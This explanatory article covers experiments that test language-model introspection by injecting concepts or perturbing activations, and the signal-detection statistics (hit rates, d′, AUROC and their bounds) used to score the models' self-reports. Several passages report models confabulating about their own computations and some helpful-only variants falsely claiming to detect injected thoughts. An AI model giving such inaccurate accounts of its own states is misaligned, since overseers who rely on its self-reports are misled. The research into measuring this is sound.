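# Measuring model introspection with graded self-report tasks

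## Asking a model about a state the experimenter has set

In research on large language models, introspection means a model's ability to report on its own internal states. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its internal states are the numbers it computes to produce each token. Several ways of supervising AI systems already depend on this ability. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gives two examples: self-critique, which assumes a model can audit the process behind its answer, and asking a model how confident it is, which assumes it can read its own uncertainty.

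The main experimental test took its present form in 2025. A researcher alters the model's internal state, asks the model whether anything has changed, and checks the answer against the alteration. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on such systems, describes the evidence as mixed on whether models have any access to their own states that an outside observer lacks.

### Why conversation cannot settle the question

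A fluent answer to "what were you thinking just now?" is weak evidence of introspection. Models learn from people's descriptions of their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything happening inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they do not have or misdescribe how they do a calculation. Psychologists call such plausible inventions confabulations, and people produce them too. Ferrara points to experiments in which people failed to notice that the researcher had swapped the outcome of their choice.

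A model's statement about itself can be true without being evidence of introspection. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard network design for language models, only because its training included that fact.

To check a self-report from a person or a model, a listener would compare it with a record of what actually happened. Language models don't come with such a record. A model learns its problem-solving strategies in training instead of having developers write them, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that these strategies "arrive inscrutable" to the model's developers. Without a record, a grader would give the same mark to a true report and one that only sounds true.

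Setting the model's state gives researchers the missing record to check its reports against. Suppose a researcher adds a representation of "bread" to the model's processing on half the trials and not on the rest. The researcher then knows, for every trial, whether "yes, something changed" is correct. Psychologists can show a person a stimulus, but they cannot put a chosen representation directly into the person's head and then ask about it.

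The record shows exactly whether anything changed, but only approximately what changed, because, as Lindsey concedes, a vector built to represent one concept may also carry other meanings for the model.

### What the experimenter alters

A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer computes are its activations. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Gemma3-27B, a Google model whose internals anyone can download and modify, has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 numbers per token.

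A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the residual stream pushes the model's processing in some direction, for example towards talking about bread. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, write the operation as

h ← h + α · v

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the injection strength. A larger α means a harder push. When v stands for a concept and the researcher then asks the model whether it notices anything, the procedure is concept injection.

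After the last layer, the model turns its residual stream into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities and samples the next token from them. When an answer starts with "yes", it is usually because "yes" had a high logit compared with "no".

### Lindsey's experiment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first concept-injection study on 29 October 2025 under the heading *Signs of introspection in large language models*. A paper version by Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, followed in January 2026.

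Lindsey built the vectors in two ways. For a set of illustrations, Lindsey used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as text in capitals and a control text, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In this example, the result was a vector for "all caps". For the systematic tests, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}" for 50 words, among them dust, poetry, secrecy and volcanoes, and recorded the activations just before the model began to answer. Lindsey then subtracted the average over 100 other words from each recording, which left the part of the activation specific to that word.

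Lindsey then gave the model a prompt in which a researcher with access to its internals explained that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that half the trials would contain an injected thought about a specific word. The researcher asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the model's answer. Sham trials used the same prompt and question with nothing added.

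A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, and name the right concept or a close relative. The claim also had to come before the concept word or together with it. One answer shows why the order mattered. With "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", stopped, and then said it had found the injected thought after all. Any reader could have drawn the same conclusion by then, because the word was already in the answer.

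Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Production models, the versions Anthropic released to the public, gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials.

A rate of 20% on 50 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. It is also the highest result from a search over layers and strengths, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The gap between the two figures remains despite these uncertainties. If the model had been claiming injected thoughts at random, it would also have claimed them in the sham trials.

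The type of failure depended on the strength of the injection. Weak injections mostly produced a plain denial. Very strong ones produced what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the concept dominated the answer or the text became garbled. At intermediate strengths, a model could deny the injection in words that reflected the injected concept. For example, when "ocean" was injected, Opus 4.1 reported no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

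Lindsey also tested two other explanations for the result. The first was that a steering vector might change any "no" to a "yes". Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the rate of "yes" did not rise. The second was that the vector might push the model to mention the concept, and the model might claim a detection just to have a reason to mention it. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model detecting nothing could talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1's success rate stayed at 18% over 50 trials, which counts against the second explanation.

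A different change of wording had a large effect. When Lindsey dropped the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model answered yes on 42% of 50 injection trials. That rate was higher than in the original result, but the model also answered yes on 20% of trials with nothing injected, and only two of the 50 injection answers showed signs of tracking the concept. Sham trials are needed to detect such false alarms, and they have to use the same question as the injection trials because the false-alarm rate depends on the question as much as on the model.

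A model's training also matters. Some "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, often claimed injected thoughts on sham trials. The helpful-only Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant". VentureBeat quoted Lindsey warning against "believing everything the model tells you about itself".

### Four conditions for a report to count as introspective

A correct answer in this experiment could still come about in an uninteresting way. Lindsey therefore sets four conditions.

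- Accuracy: the description of the internal state must be true.
- Grounding: the description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model that correctly calls itself a transformer may fail here. Concept injection tests grounding directly, since the experimenter changes the state and watches whether the report changes.
- Internality: the influence must run inside the model and not through text it has already written. The late discovery of "amphitheaters" fails this condition.
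- Metacognitive representation: the model must first register something about its own state, and the report must draw on that. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the next word comes out as "love". The sentence is true, grounded and internal, yet the model recognised nothing before the word appeared.

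Lindsey acknowledges not having demonstrated the fourth condition. The yes/no question tests it only indirectly. Pushing the model towards the word "bread" does not by itself make it say "yes", so some further step must turn the presence of an odd representation into an answer about oddness. It is unclear how elaborate that step is, but Lindsey suggests that a mechanism for detecting activations that don't fit the context might be enough.

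Later researchers have kept the conditions but changed the task. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) holds the visible text fixed and moves the injection from one position in it to another. If the model's report changes to match the injection's position, the text cannot explain the change, so this tests grounding more cleanly than a yes-or-no answer does.

### Four rates

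Lindsey's 20% combines noticing an injection with naming it. Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in open-weight models such as Gemma3-27B. They separated noticing from naming and defined four rates.

| Rate | Trials it covers | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (the hit rate, H) | Injection trials | Claim to detect an injected thought |
| False positive rate (the false-alarm rate, F) | Sham trials | Claim to detect an injected thought |
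| Introspection rate | Injection trials | Claim detection and name the right concept |
| Forced identification rate | Injection trials with a "yes" already written in | Name the right concept |

To measure the forced identification rate, the researchers begin the model's answer with a statement that there is an injected thought and stop just before the topic, which the model has to fill in. This separates the ability to name the concept from the willingness to report it.

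Lindsey's figure is thus an introspection rate, which is not directly comparable with a detection rate from another paper. In Gemma3-27B at an injection strength of 2, for example, Macar and colleagues measured a detection rate of 10.8% but an introspection rate of only 4.6%. Lindsey's summary score for each model subtracts the false positive rate from the introspection rate. This is strict because a success requires both a "yes" and the right word, while a false alarm requires only a "yes".

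Naming and noticing also call for different explanations. A model that has had a "bread" vector added at a late layer can be expected to produce the word "bread", and Macar and colleagues think this needs little explanation. They concentrate on detection because it requires the model to assess whether its state fits the context. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on large open models and found the opposite pattern, in which the models could detect an anomaly but could not reliably identify it. The models guessed common, concrete words instead, so a naming score needs a word list on which such guesses get no credit.

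Detection rates vary widely between concepts. Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B at strength 4, with 100 trials each. The mean detection rate was 38.2%, but the model never detected 63 of the concepts and detected 55 at least 90% of the time. The rate was 100% for garlic and 0% for silk. Gemma's best concepts tended to be concrete and sensory, whereas Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A different word list could change either model's overall rate considerably.

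A false positive rate measured on one set of prompts may not hold for others. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 in the prompt and recorded no false positives in that range. Some numbers outside it did produce false positives. For example, the words "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report an injected thought about apples.

### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

In August 2026 Ferrara released Open-Weight Masked Introspection (OWMI), a software framework that tests the same ability under tighter controls. It runs the model twice on an ordinary test question, such as a school arithmetic problem, and alters a single component in one of the runs rather than injecting a named concept. The component may be a point in the residual stream, an attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) or a sparse-autoencoder feature (a direction in the activations that a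 separate network has learned to pick out). The experimenter can set the component to zero, rescale it, add noise or substitute other values, and can choose the strength of the alteration.

The model then answers up to five kinds of question: whether its computation changed (detection), how sure it is of that answer (confidence), where the change occurred, what kind of thing changed, and what the change took away. Ferrara did not score the last kind because zeroing an attention head removes no concept that anyone can name, so there is no correct answer to mark against. OWMI lacks the naming test that concept injection makes possible, but it covers a much wider range of internal events.

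Three comparisons decide what a report is worth.

- Sham runs put the same questions about the same test item with nothing altered. Ferrara scores how well the reports separate altered runs from their paired shams, using two standard measures, AUROC and d′, and never the bare share of "yes" answers.
- Random perturbations push the same site in an arbitrary direction. They show whether the model picks up the particular alteration or just a general disturbance.
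- A text-only observer, a separate and unaltered copy of the model, answers matching questions from the visible text alone.

Lindsey had already injected random vectors and found that, even at a length matching a concept vector at strength 8, they led to a reported detection in only 9 of 100 trials. Ferrara objects that a random direction usually disrupts the model less than a meaningful one of the same length, which biases the comparison in favor of the meaningful one. OWMI therefore specifies a random perturbation strong enough to shift the model's next-token predictions as much as the real alteration does. This proved hard to achieve. According to the project's own page, *OWMI*, the match came within 1.1% of its target for one model and overshot by 41.2% for another. The other six models had random vectors of standard length, so their control is the older and weaker one.

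In Lindsey's procedure, the injection was still running while the model read the question, so it could have changed how the model understood the question. OWMI runs each test in two versions, one with the alteration active during the question and one with it removed beforehand. A correct report in the second version cannot come from a distorted reading of the question.

Ferrara's eight models did no better than chance at telling altered runs from sham ones. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) has since tested, with matched controls, whether models report injected pain states.

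### Yes/no reports and graded reports

In every such experiment, the researcher has to choose between a report with two levels and a graded report, which has more than two. OWMI's first question, "Did your computation change?", allows two answers, while its second, "How sure are you?", allows many. A graded report can be a rating on a scale, a stated probability, or the yes–no logit difference, which the researcher computes by subtracting the model's raw score for "no" from its raw score for "yes".

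A yes/no report shows only whether the model's evidence falls above or below a cut-off, called the criterion. In an invented example, the model can answer only "yes" or "no". On sham trials, the logit difference ("yes" minus "no") is −6, which gives "yes" a probability of about 0.2%. An injection raises the difference to −2 and the probability to about 12%. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it says "no" on every trial, and its detection rate is zero. Yet the injection raised the logit difference by four, and a cut-off of −4 would sort every trial correctly.

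Some graded reports, such as ratings and stated probabilities, are text, and a model can invent a number as easily as it can invent a feeling. The logit difference is calculated from the model's raw scores rather than the words it chooses, so researchers need access to those scores. It measures how strongly the model leans towards an answer, but the model may never give that answer. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of concept injection in models that process both images and text, used this measure. Every trial contained an injection, so "yes" was always the right answer. The researchers ranked the trials by logit difference and compared activations in the top and bottom halves to find the direction that separates states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no".

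## What a yes/no detection rate says about discrimination

A yes/no experiment counts the "yes" and "no" answers on altered trials and on sham trials. These four counts reduce to the hit rate H, which is the fraction of altered trials answered "yes", and the false-alarm rate F, which is the fraction of sham trials answered "yes". Every measure of discrimination combines H and F, and the choice of measure can affect the result more than the data do.

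Take two invented reporters, each with 100 altered trials and 100 sham trials.

| | "Yes" on altered trials | "Yes" on sham trials | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter A | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Reporter B | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Reporter A succeeds about 20% of the time and raises no false alarms, much like Claude Opus 4.1 in Lindsey's experiment. Reporter B says "yes" far more readily. Judged by detection rate alone, B is three times as good as A.

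### Subtracting the false alarms

A model can have a high hit rate without discriminating at all between injection and sham trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an example in the base version of Gemma3-27B, the model before Google trained it to act as an assistant. At the weaker strengths, it claimed an injected thought on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials, about twice A's rate, but it also claimed one on 42.3% of sham trials.

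The simplest remedy is to subtract, giving H − F. The result is 0 for a reporter that says "yes" equally often on both kinds of trial, and 1 for a perfect one. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a different scale. It is the average of the share of correct answers on altered trials, H, and on sham trials, 1 − F:

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

A scores (0.20 + 1.00)/2 = 0.60 and B scores (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60. They also have the same H − F, 0.20.

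Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is less suitable because it depends on the mix of trials. If only one trial in ten were altered, A would be right 92% of the time and B 60%, but a reporter that always said "no" would be right 90%. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, traces this objection to an 1885 critique of a method of scoring tornado forecasts.

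Balanced accuracy avoids that problem but treats equal increases in the hit rate as equal improvements in discrimination, whatever the false-alarm rate. It rises by the same amount when the hit rate goes from 0 to 0.20 with no false alarms as when it goes from 0.40 to 0.60 with a false-alarm rate of 0.40. Whether these improvements are equal depends on the evidence behind the answers.

### d′ and the criterion

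Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates the evidence from the decision. On each trial the reporter has some amount of internal evidence, x, that something has changed, and x varies from trial to trial even when nothing has changed. The reporter says "yes" when x exceeds a criterion, λ.

The standard version assumes that x follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on both kinds of trial. The distribution centres on 0 for sham trials and on d′ for altered trials. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Then

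F = Φ(−λ)

H = Φ(d′ − λ)

The function z reverses Φ: z(p) is the point with a share p of the distribution below it, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) ≈ 1.96. Applying z to both equations gives z(F) = −λ and z(H) = d′ − λ. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

If the model is right, a reporter can become stricter or laxer without changing its d′. The same two rates also locate the criterion. Measured from the centre of the sham distribution, it is λ = −z(F). Psychologists often measure it from the midpoint between the two distributions instead:

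c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A positive c means a reluctance to say "yes", and a negative c means a readiness to say it.

One of Reporter A's rates is 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each number of trials. A fair comparison requires applying it to both reporters.

| | Corrected H | Corrected F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
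|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter A | 20.5/101 = 0.203 | 0.5/101 = 0.005 | −0.83 | −2.58 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| Reporter B | 60.5/101 = 0.599 | 40.5/101 = 0.401 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In the normal model, two reporters with the same balanced accuracy differ in discrimination by a factor of three and a half. A answers "yes" only when the evidence is about 2.6 standard deviations above the sham average. Sham trials almost never reach that level, so if a fifth of altered trials do, the two distributions must be far apart. B's criterion is midway between two distributions that overlap heavily.

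### The ROC curve and the area under it

As the criterion moves from very strict to very lax, (F, H) traces the ROC curve from (0, 0), where the reporter never answers "yes", to (1, 1), where it always does. With no discrimination, the curve is the diagonal H = F. Under the normal model, it is H = Φ(d′ + z(F)), which bows further towards the top left corner as d′ grows. A yes/no experiment gives only one point on the curve.

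The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random altered trial scores higher than a random sham trial. When the criterion is set at one sham trial's score, the hit rate is the share of altered trials that score higher. Averaging this hit rate over all sham trials gives the AUROC. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives this result by integration and shows that the curve does not depend on how many trials of each kind there are. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a logit difference and the probability calculated from it give the same value.

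The area under a complete ROC curve requires no assumption about normal distributions. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, base this point on a theorem Green published in 1964. Green showed that the area equals the proportion of correct choices an unbiased observer would make when given one trial of each kind and asked which is which.

With only one point, a formula for the area has to come from somewhere else. The normal model supplies one. The difference between an altered trial's evidence and a sham trial's is itself normal, with mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The chance that this difference is positive is

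AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

For A this is Φ(1.24) ≈ 0.89, and for B it is Φ(0.35) ≈ 0.64.

The alternative is to score the answers exactly as they stand, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A random altered trial beats a random sham trial when the answers are "yes" and "no" respectively, which happens with probability H(1 − F). The trials tie when both answers are the same, and a tie counts half:

AUROC = H(1 − F) + ½[HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)] = (1 + H − F) / 2

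A wins 20% of such pairs, ties 80% and loses none, while B wins 36%, ties 48% and loses 16%. If a tie counts as half a win, both score 0.60, which is again their balanced accuracy.

In *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, Muschelli (2019) proves the formula and warns that software does not always apply it. Most programs count a tie as half, but some give no credit for ties, which leaves only H(1 − F). On the same data, two Stata commands returned 0.604 and 0.364. Without credit for ties, A would score 0.20, B would score 0.36, and a reporter that answered by tossing a coin would score 0.25. An AUROC for yes/no answers is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state how they scored ties.

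### Threshold and normal models of evidence

Reporter A's 200 answers yield an AUROC of either 0.60 or 0.89, depending on what is measured. The 0.60 is how well the answers themselves separate altered trials from sham trials, while the 0.89 is an estimate of how well the evidence behind the answers separates them. The two differ because A said "no" on 80 altered trials, and we cannot tell from the answers alone whether those trials differed internally from sham trials.

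In an all-or-none threshold model, an alteration either crosses an internal threshold or leaves no usable trace, so the trials A missed contain no usable information about the alteration. A's altered trials cross the threshold 20% of the time, and sham trials never do. If we compare a random altered trial with a random sham trial, the altered trial therefore ranks higher 20% of the time, and the other 80% of comparisons are coin tosses. The area under the ROC curve is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, and asking A for finer-grained reports would not raise it.

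Under the normal model, by contrast, the evidence on most of those 80 trials was higher than on a typical sham trial but fell short of a very strict criterion. A finer report would rank most of them above the sham trials, which is why the area reaches 0.89.

B's area also depends on the assumed model, and under a threshold model it can be larger than A's. Suppose sham trials never cross B's threshold, so that all 40 false alarms are guesses. If B detects a share p of alterations and guesses "yes" on 40% of the remaining trials, then 0.60 = p + (1 − p) × 0.40, so p is one third. The general formula is p = (H − F)/(1 − F), known as the corrected hit probability. B's area is then (1 + p)/2 = 0.67, compared with 0.60 for A.

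Macmillan and Creelman connect balanced accuracy with another model, in which the evidence is spread evenly over a fixed range and an alteration shifts the whole range upwards. Under this model, A and B differ only in their criteria. For example, let sham evidence run evenly from 0 to 1 and altered evidence from 0.2 to 1.2. A criterion of 1.0 produces A's rates and a criterion of 0.6 produces B's. For both, the area under the ROC curve is 0.68, while balanced accuracy is 0.60.

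| Model of the evidence | AUROC for A | AUROC for B |
|---|---|---|
| Two internal states, reported as they are | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A threshold that sham trials never cross, plus guessing | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Evenly spread evidence | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Normal, altered trials twice as spread out as sham trials | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Normal, equal spread | 0.89 | 0.64 |

A yes/no experiment of this design cannot show which row is correct. Each model has two adjustable quantities, such as d′ and the criterion or p and the guessing rate, and two quantities can always fit two observed rates. The choice of model matters in practice because an outside observer with an AUROC of 0.75 would do better than A under most of these models but worse under the equal-spread normal one.

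Swets argues that yes/no data have no model-free measure, because every index implies an ROC curve of a particular shape. The right test of an index is whether real curves have that shape. In experiments on people, threshold models fail this test, which counts against H − F and proportion correct. The normal model with a movable criterion does much better, but the two distributions usually differ in spread. Swets gives a near-failing D to indices that imply thresholds, a C to d′ and others that assume equal spread, and a B to those that let the spread vary.

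These grades may not carry over to language models, but some evidence from inside a model favours a graded account. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes features in Gemma3-27B whose response changes steadily with the size of the injected perturbation. These features suppress others that produce a default "no". These findings fit poorly with the view that a model registers an alteration either completely or not at all.

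Differences between concepts, by contrast, suggest a lower area. Gemma never detected some concepts and detected others almost every time. If A's 20 hits came from concepts it always detects, and its 80 misses from concepts that leave its evidence unchanged, the correct area would be 0.60 even though the evidence is graded. A less extreme mixture would still spread the evidence more widely on altered trials than on sham trials. In the table, doubling the spread on altered trials lowers A's area from 0.89 to 0.66. The equal-spread figure therefore probably overstates a cautious model's discrimination when concept-injection data are pooled over many words.

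### The range that one point allows

A single point still rules out some values of the area under the ROC curve, provided the curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. The usual argument for this condition is that a reporter could remove any dent in its curve by choosing at random between the criteria on either side, which would let it reach any point on the straight line between them. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that psychologists call concave curves "proper", while machine-learning researchers confusingly call them "convex".

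The lower bound follows directly. A concave curve through (0, 0), (F, H) and (1, 1) cannot fall below the straight lines joining those points. The area under the lines is

FH/2 + (1 − F)(1 + H)/2 = (1 + H − F)/2

So the AUROC of the yes/no answers is the smallest area the underlying evidence could have.

For the upper bound, draw a straight line with slope m that touches the curve at (F, H). A concave curve lies on or below this line everywhere, and it cannot rise above 1. The largest possible area is therefore everything under the line, cut off at a height of 1. This leaves out a triangle in the top left corner, with height 1 − H + mF and width (1 − H + mF)/m. Its area is

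(1 − H + mF)² / (2m)

The triangle is smallest when m = (1 − H)/F, where its area is 2F(1 − H). That slope is possible only if the line meets the left edge at or above zero, which requires m to be no greater than H/F and hence H to be at least 0.5. For a lower hit rate, the steepest permitted slope, H/F, gives a triangle of area F/(2H). For F ≤ 0.5, then, the bounds are:

- lower bound: (1 + H − F)/2
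- upper bound when H ≥ 0.5: 1 − 2F(1 − H)
- upper bound when H < 0.5: 1 − F/(2H)

B's area lies between 0.60 and 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.68. A's lies between 0.60 and 1.00, because the triangle disappears when F = 0. The experiment therefore leaves A's discrimination almost completely open, even though A had no false alarms on sham trials.

If the curve only has to be non-decreasing, not concave, the ranges are even wider. The area can then be anywhere from H(1 − F) to 1 − F(1 − H), which is 0.20 to 1.00 for A and 0.36 to 0.84 for B. Stein, in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, likewise finds that the bounds tighten for "well-behaved" curves. Self-reports might not produce such curves. In Lindsey's experiment, very strong injections garbled the answers, so the largest alterations could produce less evidence of a "yes" than no alteration. Normal distributions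 with unequal variances also make the curve slightly non-concave, although the areas in the table fall inside the concave ranges.

Some researchers prefer a single estimate to a range. *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity* (Zhang and Mueller, 2005) gives a formula for one, correcting an error in an earlier attempt. In the R code on *Using R to compute A (aprime) and b diagnostics*, a page from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge psychology unit, the formula works out as the midpoint between the bounds, which is 0.80 for A and 0.64 for B. For B, the midpoint is at most 0.04 from the true value if the curve is concave. For A, it could be off by 0.20 in either direction.

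The label "non-parametric" has encouraged people to overlook such assumptions. Macmillan and Creelman sampled 40 papers that cited older measures of this type. Of the 28 that had used the measures on data, nearly nine in ten justified the choice by saying that it avoided assumptions about distributions. Macmillan and Creelman showed that the best-known measure, A′, behaves much as if the evidence followed particular distributions, and that the implied distributions change with the level of accuracy.

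### Zero false alarms and perfect hit rates

A made no false alarms in 100 sham trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. A rate of 3% rather than 0 would lower balanced accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.585, but it would change d′ a lot, because z changes very quickly when the rate is near zero. Under the equal-spread normal model with H at 0.20, a true false-alarm rate of 3% gives a d′ of 1.04 and an area of 0.77, while a rate of 0.1% gives 2.25 and 0.94. The sham trials provide little basis for choosing between these two rates. A rate of 3% would also lower the upper bound on the area for a concave curve from 1.00 to 0.925.

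The log-linear correction does not remove the uncertainty. It replaces zero with a value that depends on the number of sham trials:

| Sham trials, all answered "no" | Corrected F | A's d′ | Area under the equal-spread normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.024 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 2.46 | 0.96 |

A's answers on altered trials are the same in every row. Another common correction replaces a count of 0 with 0.5 and leaves other counts unchanged, which gives A a d′ of 1.73 with 100 sham trials. The choice of correction matters less here than the number of trials. Comparing the d′ of two models with no false alarms is safe only if both had the same number of sham trials, and even then it is a comparison of their hit rates.

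The same difficulty arises at the opposite extreme, when the hit rate reaches 1. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six models could tell their own words from a user's. Each model either received a complete word pair or supplied the second word itself, and then said where that word had come from. In the first experiment, the models recognised every word they had supplied, because those words were still in their context. With "my own word" as the "yes" answer, the hit rate was always 1, so differences in d′ could come only from false alarms. Ranjan and colleagues say that d′ in these data measures how conservative the answers were, not true discrimination.

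Gemma 3 12B's results show how misleading the number can be. In one version of the task, the model attributed only 47.9% of the user's words correctly and called the rest its own. With 144 trials of each kind, the log-linear correction gives a d′ of about 2.65 and an implied area of 0.97, which would normally indicate excellent discrimination. Scored directly, the same answers have an AUROC of 0.74. A concave ROC curve through the observed point could have any area from 0.74 to 1.00, so a researcher cannot tell from that point whether the model had good evidence and a lax criterion or said "mine" whenever it was unsure.

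### More levels of answer, more points on the curve

The threshold model and the equal-spread normal model fit A's first point on the curve equally well, but asking A to be less strict would give a second point that could help to distinguish them. Suppose the new instructions raised A's false-alarm rate to 40%, the same as B's. Under the threshold model, A would add guesses to its 20% of real detections and reach a hit rate of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52%. Under the equal-spread normal model, its hit rate would reach 93%.

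A graded report supplies such points without a second experiment. Muschelli notes that a graded answer has one fewer cut-off than it has levels, and each cut-off gives its own pair of F and H. Suppose A now answers on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 replaces its old "yes". The counts below are invented to match the two models.

| Rating | Sham trials | Altered trials, threshold model | Altered trials, equal-spread normal model |
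|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 48 |
| 2 | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| 1 | 60 | 48 | 7 |

Counting only a 4 as "yes" gives F = 0 and H = 0.20 under both models, as before. If a 3 also counts, F rises to 0.10, and H rises to 0.28 under the threshold model and 0.68 under the normal model. Counting 2s as well gives F = 0.40, with H = 0.52 under the threshold model and 0.93 under the normal model. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.60 for the threshold model and 0.86 for the normal model. The normal model's area is slightly less than 0.89 because the straight lines lie below the curve.

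In Ferrara's data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, gave the same answer on every scorable trial when asked whether its computation had changed. H and F were therefore equal, and the AUROC was exactly 0.500. The yes/no answers gave no useful point on the ROC curve, because a constant answer puts the point at (0, 0) or (1, 1), and every ROC curve passes through both. The model also stated how confident it was, and its confidence tended to be lower on altered trials. These confidence ratings separated altered trials from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647.

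## Pushes towards "yes" and reluctance to say it

A model may answer "yes" more or less often while its ability to detect an injection stays the same. An injection may make "yes" a more likely answer to any question, which inflates the hit rate. Training may also have taught the model to deny having inner states, which lowers the hit rate even when the injection has left a clear trace. Researchers look for both effects in the yes–no logit difference, because it can change even when the answer doesn't.

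### The push towards "yes"

The argument against treating "yes" as detection has four steps.

1. Adding a concept vector raises the yes–no logit difference on the detection question.
2. The same vector raises it just as much on questions unrelated to the model's state, such as whether the Earth is flat.
3. An effect that is the same for every question is not a response to what the detection question asks.
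4. Extra "yes" answers on injection trials are therefore no evidence that the model noticed the injection.

Sham trials don't control for the push towards "yes", because they contain no injection to cause it. A model with no access to its own state could therefore have a high hit rate and no false alarms. Graded reports have the same problem. If every injection adds three logits to "yes", the logit difference will separate injection trials from sham trials with a high AUROC.

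The control has to be a different question asked under the same injection. If L is the yes–no logit difference, the net signal is

net signal = (L injected − L baseline) on the detection question − (L injected − L baseline) on a factual question

A positive value means that the injection shifted the model's answer further towards "yes" on the detection question than on the factual one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Godet found in 2025 that the two shifts were similar in Mistral-22B.

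In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the net signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a certain sentence, added a concept vector to that sentence's tokens, and asked whether the model had detected anything. Without an injection, the logit difference was −3.96, a clear "no". They scored each trial on its change from this baseline. The best of 40 combinations of layer and strength reached 97.3% accuracy, against 50% by chance.

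The same injections moved the factual questions about as far. In the combination that scored 97.3%, the detection question shifted by 3.19 logits and the factual questions by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999 and the net signal averaged −0.01 logits. The correlation alone would not rule out detection, since the shifts would also correlate perfectly if the detection question always moved twice as far. But because the net signal is near zero, there is no extra shift on the detection question for detection to explain.

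Even under the most effective injection, the model still leaned towards "no" on average (−3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77), so the 97.3% is not a rate of "yes" answers. Injections at layer 8 and later moved answers to both kinds of question slightly towards "no".

These results come from one small model, which did far better when Hahami and colleagues asked it which of ten sentences contained the injection. In a later paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) limit the objection to small models, citing Lindsey's factual control in the much larger Claude models.

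### A pull towards uncertainty

The two shifts do not match as closely in other models. *Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026), a study published on the forum LessWrong, made the same comparison in 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The average net signal was +0.013 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. Individual models were far from that average, with net signals of +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B and +3.27 in Llama-3B, but −2.79 in OLMo-7B and −2.83 in Qwen-32B. A net signal of +4.14 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 63, so injections affected the two questions very differently in some models even though the average was near zero.

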